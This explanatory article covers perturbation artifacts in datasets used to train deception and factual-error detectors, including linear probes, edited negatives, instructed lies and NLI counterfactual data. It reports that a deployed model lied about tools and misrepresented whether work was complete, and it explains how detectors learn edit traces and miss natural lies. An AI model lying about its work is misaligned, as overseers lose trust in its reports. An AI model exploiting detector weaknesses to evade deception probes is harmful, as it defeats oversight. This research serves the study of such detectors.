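# Perturbation artifacts in safety datasets built by editing genuine examples

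## What are edited negatives, and what can a detector learn from them?

A perturbation artifact is a feature that enters a dataset because its builders made some of the examples by altering others. The problem matters most for datasets that teach a program to tell true statements from false ones, honest answers from lies, or good answers from bad. Such a dataset needs both good and bad examples. Good ones are usually easy to find, since an encyclopedia contains millions of sentences, most of them true. Builders often make the bad ones by editing good ones, for instance by swapping a name or inserting "not". A program trained on the result may learn to recognise the edits, and so score well on similar data without learning much about truth or honesty.

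A *genuine example* is a text that has the desired property, such as being true or honest, and that nobody altered for the dataset. An *edited negative* is an example of the undesired class made by altering a genuine example, and its *edit type* is the kind of alteration, such as a negation or a swapped name. A *natural negative* is an example of the undesired class that arose without an edit, such as a language model's own mistake or lie.

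### Detectors, probes and reward models

A *detector* is any model that scores a text for a property such as deception or factual error. Some detectors work from the text itself, and others from activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the text. A *probe* is a small classifier that works on activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls probes the most commonly proposed technique for detecting deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight linear probes, each of which computes a weighted sum of the activations. The probes differed mainly in their training data, so the study in effect compared datasets.

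A *reward model* scores how good an answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and then use its scores to train a language model.

An *on-policy example* is a text that the model under study produced itself, not one written by a person or another model. The difference matters for lie detection because, as Von Klinski and colleagues point out, some earlier work supplied false statements in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would ever make those statements itself.

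Researchers often report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case is whatever the detector looks for, so a lie is a positive case for a lie detector even though it is a negative example in the dataset. With 100 lies and 100 honest answers, there are 10,000 pairs, and if the lie gets the higher score in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC describes performance only on the test set used to measure it. If the same editing procedure produced the negatives for training and testing, a program that only detects edits can get the same 0.9 as one that detects lies.

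### Why builders edit genuine text

Natural negatives can be scarce. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT use. Per 100,000 turns, they counted 206.8 cases of lying about tools, 259.1 of misrepresenting whether work was complete, and 322.3 of fabricating facts. At that rate, finding 1,000 natural lies about tools would mean searching about 480,000 turns. GPT-5 graders labelled the conversations, and Williams and colleagues note that they could often detect deception only when the model's written reasoning revealed its intent. Lies are also scarce in some human data. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) draws on twelve games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in which the players marked their own lies. Fewer than 1.7% of all messages were deceptive.

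Factual errors are often plentiful but hard to label reliably. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, cite studies that found factual inconsistencies in up to 30% of machine-written summaries. When they had crowd workers label such errors, agreement between the workers was too low to rely on. Earlier researchers had reached an agreement coefficient of 0.75 only by gathering twelve annotations per example. More careful recruitment can improve agreement. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, chose thirty annotators from a larger pool and had three of them label each of 5,000 ChatGPT responses, reaching a coefficient of 0.811. The annotators found hallucinations (unsupported or false content) in 977 responses, or 19.5%. This probably overstates the everyday rate, because the team had picked queries on which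 ChatGPT's answers differed most from one another.

Deception is harder to label than error because the label depends on what the speaker believed. People detect deception poorly, as *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) notes, so they make unreliable annotators. Smith and colleagues add that apparent deception in realistic settings is often at least as hard to label as constructed deception, because more alternative explanations fit the behaviour. These difficulties make it appealing to generate lies deliberately, and *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) states that "to detect lies, we first need models that lie."

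Editing is also meant to control for features that vary with the label in natural data. In a collection of film reviews, for example, the genre of the film may predict whether the review is favourable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore asked crowd workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. If two texts share their topic, length and style but have opposite labels, those shared features cannot separate them, and the remaining difference should be the property of interest. Training data made of originals and minimally edited versions with the opposite label is called *counterfactually augmented data*. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applies the same idea to testing.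 A contrast set is a group of examples close to one original, and a model passes only if it labels every member correctly.

The argument for control applies to what the two texts share, but not to whatever editing adds. Kaushik and colleagues edited reviews in both directions, from unfavourable to favourable and the reverse, so an edited review could carry either label. In a dataset that pairs genuine examples with edited negatives, only the negatives are edited, so any trace of editing predicts the label.

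### Four ways to make a negative

The most expensive method is the minimal human edit. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In one premise from the dataset by Kaushik and colleagues, some students are in a lecture hall. A worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned entailment into contradiction. Each revision cost $0.65 and took about four or five minutes. The team rejected roughly 2% of the dataset's revised reviews and discarded about 9% of the inference data after other workers checked the labels.

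Rule-based edits take far less work to produce. Kryściński and colleagues took sentences from news articles and used a program to negate them or swap a name, number or pronoun. One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because the program grouped people, places and institutions together and picked the replacement at random. A reader can reject that sentence without opening the article. The program also paraphrased some sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back, kept their label as "correct", and added random noise to examples of both classes. These steps weaken the link between being altered and being labeled incorrect, though a paraphrase leaves different traces from a swapped name.

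A language model can do the rewriting more skillfully. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question, its right answer and some background knowledge, and asked it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The prompt included an example that changed "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two candidates using different methods, then picked the more convincing one. The wrong answers are smoother than "coach Bordeaux", but ChatGPT wrote all of them, while the right answers come from an existing dataset, so each answer's label also identifies its source.

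Deception probes usually rely on scripted or instructed lies. In a scripted lie, the builder supplies the false words and the model only processes them. In an instructed lie, the model writes the falsehood because a prompt pushes it to. Von Klinski and colleagues told models "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. In the example they print, the answer is that the government faked it, but under the ordinary assistant prompt it is that the landing was real. The dataset in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) likewise pairs each trivia question with one prompt that encourages honesty and another that induces lying.

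Strictly speaking, instructed lying produces examples without editing, since nobody alters a true answer, and the responses can be fully on-policy. The builder alters the instruction instead, which can leave a trace much as an edit does. Von Klinski and colleagues observe that the system prompt alone predicted the label perfectly in their own data before they corrected for it, and that several earlier probes were trained on data with the same flaw.

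### Three failures on one sentence pair

Suppose a news article reports that a museum opened its east wing in 1987, after two years of repairs. A builder takes a true sentence from it and makes a false one:

- Genuine example: "The museum opened its east wing in 1987, after two years of repairs."
- Edited negative: "The museum did not open its east wing in 1987, after two years of repairs."

The false sentence contains the word "not", and its last phrase no longer fits the verb. Both features belong to the *edit signature*, which is any feature a text has because someone edited it, whatever property the edit was meant to change. A detector that relies on the signature will also flag "The museum did not open its east wing in 1978, after two years of repairs", which is true. That sentence is a *label-preserving edit*, which the builder made in the same way as the negatives but without changing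 the target property. A detector that relies on the signature also doesn't need the article, so researchers test for this problem with a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier that isn't given information the task requires. If it can sort true sentences from false ones without seeing the article, the data contain a shortcut.

Suppose a detector does consult the article and handles negation correctly, so that it flags the false sentence about 1987 and passes the true one about 1978. If every edit in its training data was a negation, it may still pass "The museum opened its east wing in 1997, after two years of repairs". What it learned is correct but incomplete because of *narrow edit coverage*, which means that the edits show only a few of the ways a text can lack the property. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the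 example of a premise about two children eating pizza. If the edits only ever change "eating" to "drinking", a model can rely entirely on verbs and miss the change from "two" children to "three". Human editors do not spread their edits evenly. In the inference data of Kaushik and colleagues, Joshi and He counted 2,760 examples that replaced a short phrase, 344 that changed a quantity and 200 that changed a negation.

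Better coverage would not guarantee success on natural negatives. Asked about the museum, a language model might write, "A local shipping family paid for the east wing, which opened in 1987," when the article mentions no such family. The model has added a fluent detail that fits the context, rather than changing a word in a true sentence, and a detector trained on altered dates and names may miss it. This failure is a *mismatch between edited and natural negatives*. The two can differ in the kind of error and its phrasing. For lies, they can also differ in the computation that produced the words, which matters when the detector is a probe.

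A detector can score poorly on natural negatives for several reasons. It may have relied on traces of editing that natural text lacks, its training edits may have covered too few kinds of error, or the natural errors may not resemble any edit. False alarms on label-preserving edits suggest that it relied on traces of editing, while misses on edit types absent from training suggest that the training edits were too narrow.

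### When the edit leaves the label wrong

All of this assumes that the edited negative is actually negative. If the builder swaps "museum" for "gallery", but the article uses both words for the same building, the builder has labeled a true sentence as false.

Builders who edit by machine often use a language model to check whether each edit worked. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested that practice on news topics, film-review sentiment and natural language inference. Five language models rewrote texts to change the label, using two prompting methods. The team compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people, who assessed 45 rewrites for each combination of generator and dataset. The human judges found that the label had flipped in 62–87% of the news rewrites and 42–73% of the sentiment rewrites, depending on the generator and method. Even the best judge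 model differed from the human flip rate by 22.78% on average.

The judges mostly counted too few flips on news and too many on sentiment. For one set of 45 sentiment rewrites, a judge counted 97.77% as flips, while people counted 57.78%. Overcounting is worse for someone building a dataset, because it lets in failed edits with the wrong label. Judges matched people best when they came from a different model family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Judges that had been fine-tuned on it generally classified ordinary examples most accurately but matched people poorly on the edited ones, so accuracy on ordinary text is a bad guide to choosing a judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fully automated pipeline is insufficient and that people need to stay involved.

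The human verdicts are a shaky standard. Agreement between annotators was moderate (coefficient 0.55), and they accepted all the inference rewrites, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that inserted keywords swayed them. In one failed edit of a baseball report, the generator inserted "stock market" but left the pitcher Randy Johnson and both teams in place. Someone who did not recognise his name could easily file the report under business. People may respond to the edit signature too, so the 22.78% measures the difference between two imperfect sets of judgments.

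Wrong labels make a detector more likely to learn the signature during training. Suppose half the examples in a dataset are genuine and half are edited, and one edit in five failed, leaving a true sentence labelled false. A detector that judged truth perfectly would match only 90% of the labels, while one that merely recognised edits would match all of them.

Constructed lies may not be real lies, because the speaker may not believe they are false. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, and they keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They concede that a role-play prompt may still lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. Smith and colleagues found a likely example when they told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model.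 Gemini was very hard to talk out of the role, and they interpreted this as a real change of belief. Training a model to lie does not remove the problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively or to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Collections of human deception have a similar weakness. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) points out that people asked by researchers to write deceptive texts may concentrate on the writing and have no real intention of deceiving anyone.

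## Why would a model learn the edit instead of the property?

Training adjusts a detector to separate the two classes in its data as well as possible. If the classes differ in both the property and the edit signature, the best detector for that data uses both and relies more on whichever separates the classes more cleanly. A simple example with two numbers per text can show how much this weakens detection of the property itself.

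### A worked example

Let *r* measure the property, such as how well a sentence agrees with its source. It is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 1 in genuine examples and −1 in negatives, whether edited or natural. Let *s* measure something irrelevant that editing changes, such as awkward phrasing. Its variance is also 1, but its mean is 0 in untouched text and 3 in edited text. Within each kind of text, *r* and *s* vary independently.

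Suppose a builder trains a detector on equal numbers of genuine examples and edited negatives. The most accurate rule compares how probable a text's two values are under each class. The logarithm of that ratio is

2*r* − 3*s* + 4.5,

and a positive score means "genuine". The weight on *s* is larger because the class means lie 3 apart in *s* and only 2 apart in *r*. Nothing has gone wrong in training, since no other rule makes fewer errors on data of this kind.

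Genuine examples score 6.5 on average and edited negatives −6.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the detector classifies about 96% of a similar test set correctly. Natural negatives also have a low *r*, but their *s* stays near 0 because nobody edited them. They score 2.5 on average, which is on the genuine side, so the detector catches only 24% of them.

| | 2*r* − 3*s* + 4.5 | *r* alone |
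|---|---|---|
| Edited negatives caught | 96% | 84% |
| Natural negatives caught | 24% | 84% |
| Genuine examples wrongly flagged | 4% | 16% |
| Label-preserving edits wrongly flagged | 76% | 16% |
| AUROC, genuine against edited negatives | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, genuine against natural negatives | 0.78 | 0.92 |

A builder who has only edited negatives to test on would therefore pick the detector that is worse at finding natural ones.

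Part of the failure comes from a badly placed threshold. Moving it to 4.5, midway between the averages for genuine examples and natural negatives, raises the share of natural negatives caught to 71% but flags 29% of genuine examples. No threshold can fix the rest, because *s* carries no information in untouched text. The term −3*s* therefore only adds noise to the ranking, which lowers the AUROC to 0.78.

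The damage grows when the property is hard to measure. If noise raises the variance of the detector's reading of *r* from 1 to 4, the best weight on *r* falls from 2 to 0.5 while the weight on *s* stays at −3. Accuracy on the edited test set barely changes, at 94%, but the detector now catches only 10% of natural negatives. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, derived a similar effect in a linear Gaussian model, where noise in the feature that determines the label shifts weight onto a feature that is merely correlated with the label. They liken this noise to the imperfect representations that networks learn from limited data, but acknowledge that the analogy is speculative.

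Suppose the builder also edits every genuine example, without changing its truth, so that *s* averages 3 in both classes. The *s* terms then cancel in the ratio, so the detector uses only *r* and catches 84% of natural negatives, even though it saw none in training. If the builder edits only half of the genuine examples this way, the standard linear discriminant still gives *s* a weight of about −0.7, compared with 2 for *r*, and catches about 58% of natural negatives. The cancellation also depends on both kinds of edit having the same effect on *s*, which may not be true of real edits.

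### Edits that run in both directions

In counterfactually augmented data, edits run in both directions between labels, so a general trace of editing like *s* does not predict the label. Joshi and He found a different problem in such data, narrow edit coverage.

In Joshi and He's setup, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has *robust features*, whose relation to the label is the same in training and in use, and *spurious features*, whose relation to the label can change. In film reviews, words of praise would be robust and the film's genre spurious. The robust features are normally distributed around *y*μ_r and the spurious ones around *y*μ_s, where μ_r and μ_s are fixed vectors. Joshi and He fit a linear model by least squares, assuming unlimited data. In the original examples, both sets of features predict the label in the same way, so the data doesn't distinguish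 them and the model uses both.

An edit adds a vector to an example's features and reverses its label. The ideal edit adds −2*y*μ_r to the robust features, which moves the example from its own class mean to the other one, and adds nothing to the spurious features. Genre, a spurious feature, is then uncorrelated with the label across the originals and their edited partners, so least squares gives it no weight. The fitted model matches the robust model, which ignores spurious features, and the editors never had to identify which features were spurious.

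If the robust features instead fall into two groups and the editors alter only the first, the second group stays fixed while the label flips, as genre does. Least squares then gives the second group a weight of zero too, as if those robust features were spurious.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, has the same tendency. Within a pair, the unedited features add the same amount to the scores of the original and its edited partner, so only changes to the weights on edited features can push the two scores apart.

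Incomplete edits can be worse than none if they cover too little of the robust signal. Joshi and He's Proposition 1 assumes that all features have unit variance and that μ_r and μ_s each have length 1. In the test data, the robust features behave as before, while the spurious ones are pure noise. A model's error is the average squared difference between its score and the robust model's. Let *a* be the squared length of the part of μ_r that the editors alter, which is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. According to the proposition, training with incomplete edits gives a larger error than training without edits if *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

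That threshold is too high because the published proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited robust features when it expands the squared error. These features are correlated in the test data because both depend on the label. With the missing term restored, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)). The error without edits is 1/6, so the threshold falls to *a* = 1/2. When *a* is 0.6, the corrected error is 0.125, so the edits help, although the published condition implies that they do harm. Classification accuracy gives the same threshold, since edits that cover half the signal and no edits both give 76% accuracy, compared with 84% for the robust model. The corrected result still supports Joshi and He's main point that edits with narrow coverage can be worse than none.

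The comparison also depends on the test data. If the spurious features there were correlated with the wrong label instead of being noise, the model trained without edits would fall to chance, and a model trained on even very narrow edits would do better. Joshi and He's experiments on real edits, described in the next section, are therefore a better guide to practice than any particular value of *a*.

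### When editing removes a word's correlation with the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, gives any information about the label. With two classes, each label therefore has probability 1/2 given any word. They argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone.

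Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as selective rejection. A person draws examples from an unbiased source. If an example contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label, the person discards it with probability *q* and draws again. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the favoured label has probability 1/(2 − *q*), which is two thirds when *q* is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias but makes it easier to detect. When *q* is 0.1, the probability is only 52.6%, and the word must occur about 3,250 times before that figure is three standard errors above one half.

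Models learn such correlations. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, and gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the data with the 50 least associated. The model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was one of the strongly associated words. On a much smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

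Their analysis of editing starts from a biased dataset. Someone picks an example, changes it and labels the result by hand. For a given word in the edited texts, let *f* be the probability that the edit flipped the label, and *c* the probability that the edit put the word there. Under strong independence assumptions, the label that the word originally favoured now has probability

[1 − *q*(*f* − *cf* + *c*/2)] / (2 − *q*).

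This equals one half in only three cases: the original data had no bias (*q* = 0), the edit introduced every occurrence of the word (*c* = 1), or edits flip the label exactly half the time (*f* = 1/2). Gardner and colleagues consider only the last practical and advise dataset builders to flip labels about half the time, whatever words they are changing.

The advice is compatible with Joshi and He's ideal edits, which flip every label, because the formula describes the edited texts alone, while Joshi and He train on the originals and edited texts together. Suppose every edit flips the label and leaves a particular word in place. If that word appears with one label 2/3 of the time in the originals, it appears with the other label 2/3 of the time in the edited texts. The edited set is then as biased as the originals, in the opposite direction, but the two sets together are balanced.

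Gardner and colleagues tested their formula on edited examples from two existing contrast sets. In BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median flip rate per word was 0.429. Many words in the original questions correlated detectably with the answer, but almost none did after editing. In film reviews, the median flip rate was 1, and the edited reviews had about as many correlated words as the originals. Both results fit the formula, but two datasets are a limited test of it.

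The independence assumptions fail badly when a builder edits only genuine examples and only to make them false. Inserting "not" is then closely tied to flipping the label. Suppose "not" appears in 10% of the genuine examples and 60% of the edited negatives, with equal numbers of each. Then 86% of the texts containing "not" are negatives, even if the source text had no such bias. Gardner and colleagues warn that edits which violate their assumptions can add bias to unbiased data, and that people cannot realistically make edits that satisfy them.

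Critics have also questioned whether single-word correlations are the right target. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) built a small grammar for restaurant opinions and found that such correlations arise even when annotators are unbiased. They vanish only if, among other things, people say that food "isn't" good or bad as often as they say that it "is". A word can also change the label without being correlated with it, as "isn't" does when it is perfectly balanced. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the task. Word counts can therefore suggest candidates for an edit signature but cannot confirm them.

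*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) points out that a dataset can be balanced for every word and still contain shortcuts. Its example has four training texts, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would still leave shortcuts in longer combinations, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn.

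The worked example avoids a further difficulty by making *s* irrelevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from those that are necessary but not sufficient. The distinction depends on how likely replacing the feature is to change the label, and how likely adding it is to produce the label. Both are unlikely for a director's name in a film review. Replacing a negation is likely to change the label, but adding one is unlikely to produce it.

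The negated sentence about the museum's east wing contains both kinds. A detector should ignore the sentence's ill-fitting last phrase but not the word "not", because removing that word would make the sentence true. The detector needs to learn how "not" combines with the date, which a weighted sum of separate words cannot express. Setting the weight on "not" to zero would remove the shortcut, but also information the detector needs for the task.

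### What these models leave out

This theory takes the features as given and mostly concerns which linear rule fits best, but networks with hidden layers can rely on a shortcut more than the best rule does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data from two Gaussian features, much like *r* and *s*, for which the best rule is linear. They varied how reliably each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it, for example by making one feature much larger in scale. Linear models stayed close to the best rule. Networks with just one hidden layer of non-linear units relied too heavily on the easier feature, and adding layers increased that reliance. When one feature was much easier to extract than the other, networks preferred it even though it was less reliable. If an edit signature is easier to extract than truth,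 which seems likely for an inserted "not" or a clumsy name swap, the problem is worse than the worked example suggests.

Non-linear learners also complicate the remedy. In the worked example, a detector that stops using *s* automatically falls back on *r*. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick tested whether this happens in a small neural network trained on sequences of ten numbers (*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, 2020). At first, an easy feature, the presence of the number 2, always accompanied a harder one that determined the label, such as two identical numbers in a row. They added counterexamples with only the easy feature, which correspond to label-preserving edits, and counterexamples with only the hard feature, which correspond to natural negatives.

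Across nearly 1,200 trained models, the first kind improved accuracy on cases with only the easy feature but had no significant effect on cases with only the hard one. For the hardest feature, the network could drop the easy feature without properly learning the hard one, even when the data was perfectly balanced. Small additions, up to about 1% of the training data, often made the network switch to a different rule based on the same easy feature. If detectors behave the same way, label-preserving edits would reduce false alarms without necessarily helping to catch natural negatives. The experiment used invented sequences and a network with no pretraining, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in language models.

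The proportion of edited examples in the training data also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, most of which share a shortcut. The networks learn the directions of the large clusters faster and still give them more weight when training ends. If the cluster means are perpendicular and of length 1 and the variance is 1, their formula gives a cluster with 45% of the data about 6.5 times the weight of one with 5%. With a variance of 0.01, the ratio is about 1.2. Adding a few natural negatives to a large edited dataset may therefore have little influence when examples vary widely. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a related effect in networks trained with cross-entropy, in which learning one predictive feature quickly can stop the network from learning another.

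Pretraining could make a model more or less likely to learn the property instead of the edit. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. A language model that already represents whether a claim is true can extract *r* more easily than a network trained from scratch, but it may represent negation and awkward phrasing even more clearly.

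Linear probes are the detectors closest to the worked example, since they compute a weighted sum of the language model's fixed activations. The narrow-coverage argument could also apply to them, and in one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the only probes that failed were two trained on minimal contrast pairs. The theory cannot predict such a result, because the result depends on how strongly a particular model's activations encode the property and the edit.

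## What happened when people edited sentences for natural language inference?

Much of the early evidence on edited training data comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The instructions for SNLI illustrated the labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

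For SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis for each label, which produced about 570,000 pairs. MultiNLI later used a similar method with premises from ten sources, including fiction and telephone conversations. The workers wrote new hypotheses to fit a label instead of editing existing ones, so any clues to the label are not edit signatures, but they are the problem that researchers first tried to fix by editing.

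### Hypotheses that give away the label

Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it was right 67.0% of the time. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their neural classifier reached 69.0% on SNLI.

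Particular words explain much of this. To write contradictions, workers often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added details ("tall", "sad") or reasons ("because"), which also made the sentences longer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example about the two dogs prompted some of these habits, since its entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors".

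Models given the premise also seemed to benefit from the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

Some of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested contained altered sentences. One of them, FN+, was made by replacing single words. "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the framework works" as an entailment, and "That is the road the system works" as a non-entailment. Both labels involved a word swap, but the swaps for non-entailments broke the grammar more often, so broken grammar predicted the label. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 61.1%, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues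 found that 88% of 50 hypotheses it had correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labeled not entailed.

In another dataset, DPR, the builders wrote each hypothesis by replacing a pronoun with a noun. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", for example, they replaced "they" with either the right noun or the wrong one. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 50%, which is chance. This is only weak support for the cancellation in the worked example, because DPR has about 3,400 pairs, which may have been too few for the classifier to find a clue.

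Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the clues stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone. BERT scored 86–96% on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict a premise. GPT-4's habits also overlapped with people's, since a classifier trained only on people's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's.

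Not every dataset contains strong clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models with 27 billion parameters scored 21–29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

### Minimal edits as a cure

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton designed their edits so that the hypothesis alone would not reveal the label. They took 1,750 training pairs from SNLI and asked workers to revise the hypothesis while keeping the premise, once for each of the other two labels. Other workers revised the premise while keeping the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "A man is outside", one worker changed the premise so that a man in front of a grill became a man in front of a chair, which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

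Each original therefore had four edited versions. Three of the five resulting pairs shared a hypothesis but had different labels, so a model had to use the premise to tell them apart. After quality checks, the training set contained about 1,670 originals and 6,660 edited pairs.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on different mixtures and tested it on original pairs and on both kinds of edited pair:

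| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of equal size, including the edits raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises by 20 points. These edits changed the label but not the hypothesis, so a model that relies on the hypothesis has to fail on them. BERT evidently learned to make more use of the premise. Accuracy rose by only 3.5 points on revised hypotheses and fell by 4.3 points on ordinary pairs. The same procedure produced the edits for training and testing, so these figures do not show how the model would do on unedited text from elsewhere.

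The hypothesis-only classifier became less accurate, as intended. Kaushik and colleagues report that its accuracy on original SNLI pairs fell from 69% to 44%, but the 69% came from training on 500,000 pairs. When trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, the classifier scored 60.2%, so the edits account for about 16 of the 25 points lost, and the smaller training set accounts for the rest.

They also tested for an edit signature by training classifiers to tell edited text from originals. For inference, BERT scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, while labelling everything as edited would have scored 66.7%. On film reviews, BERT scored 77.3% against a baseline of 50%. People can apparently change a short caption without leaving much of a trace, at least for a model of that period trained on a few thousand examples, but they find it harder in a long review.

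### The comparison with ordinary data

The money spent on edits could buy new examples instead. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the two options using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text. They trained it on the 8,300 originals and edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the originals alone. They then tested it on MultiNLI, whose premises come from different kinds of text, rather than on more edited sentences.

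Adding the edits to the originals helped, but the median accuracy of models trained on this mixture was no better than that of models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that more varied language may explain the improvement. The originals contained about 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, the edited mixture 42,500 and the ordinary sample 60,200. A minimal edit repeats most of its source, so it adds less new language than a freshly written pair. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. On that assumption, they see no obvious reason to collect such edits for training.

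Joshi and He found that the effect of training on edited sentences depended on the model and the amount of data. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. The edits helped RoBERTa only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He infer that a better-pretrained model can already learn much of what the edits were supposed to teach from ordinary examples.

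### Training on one edit type at a time

Their explanation for the disappointing results is narrow edit coverage, which their linear model predicts can do harm. To test it on real edits, they used rules to sort the inference edits by Kaushik and colleagues into six types. For each of the three largest types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and the 700 matching edits. The baseline was a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The columns below show accuracy on each type of test edit, averaged over five runs:

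| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

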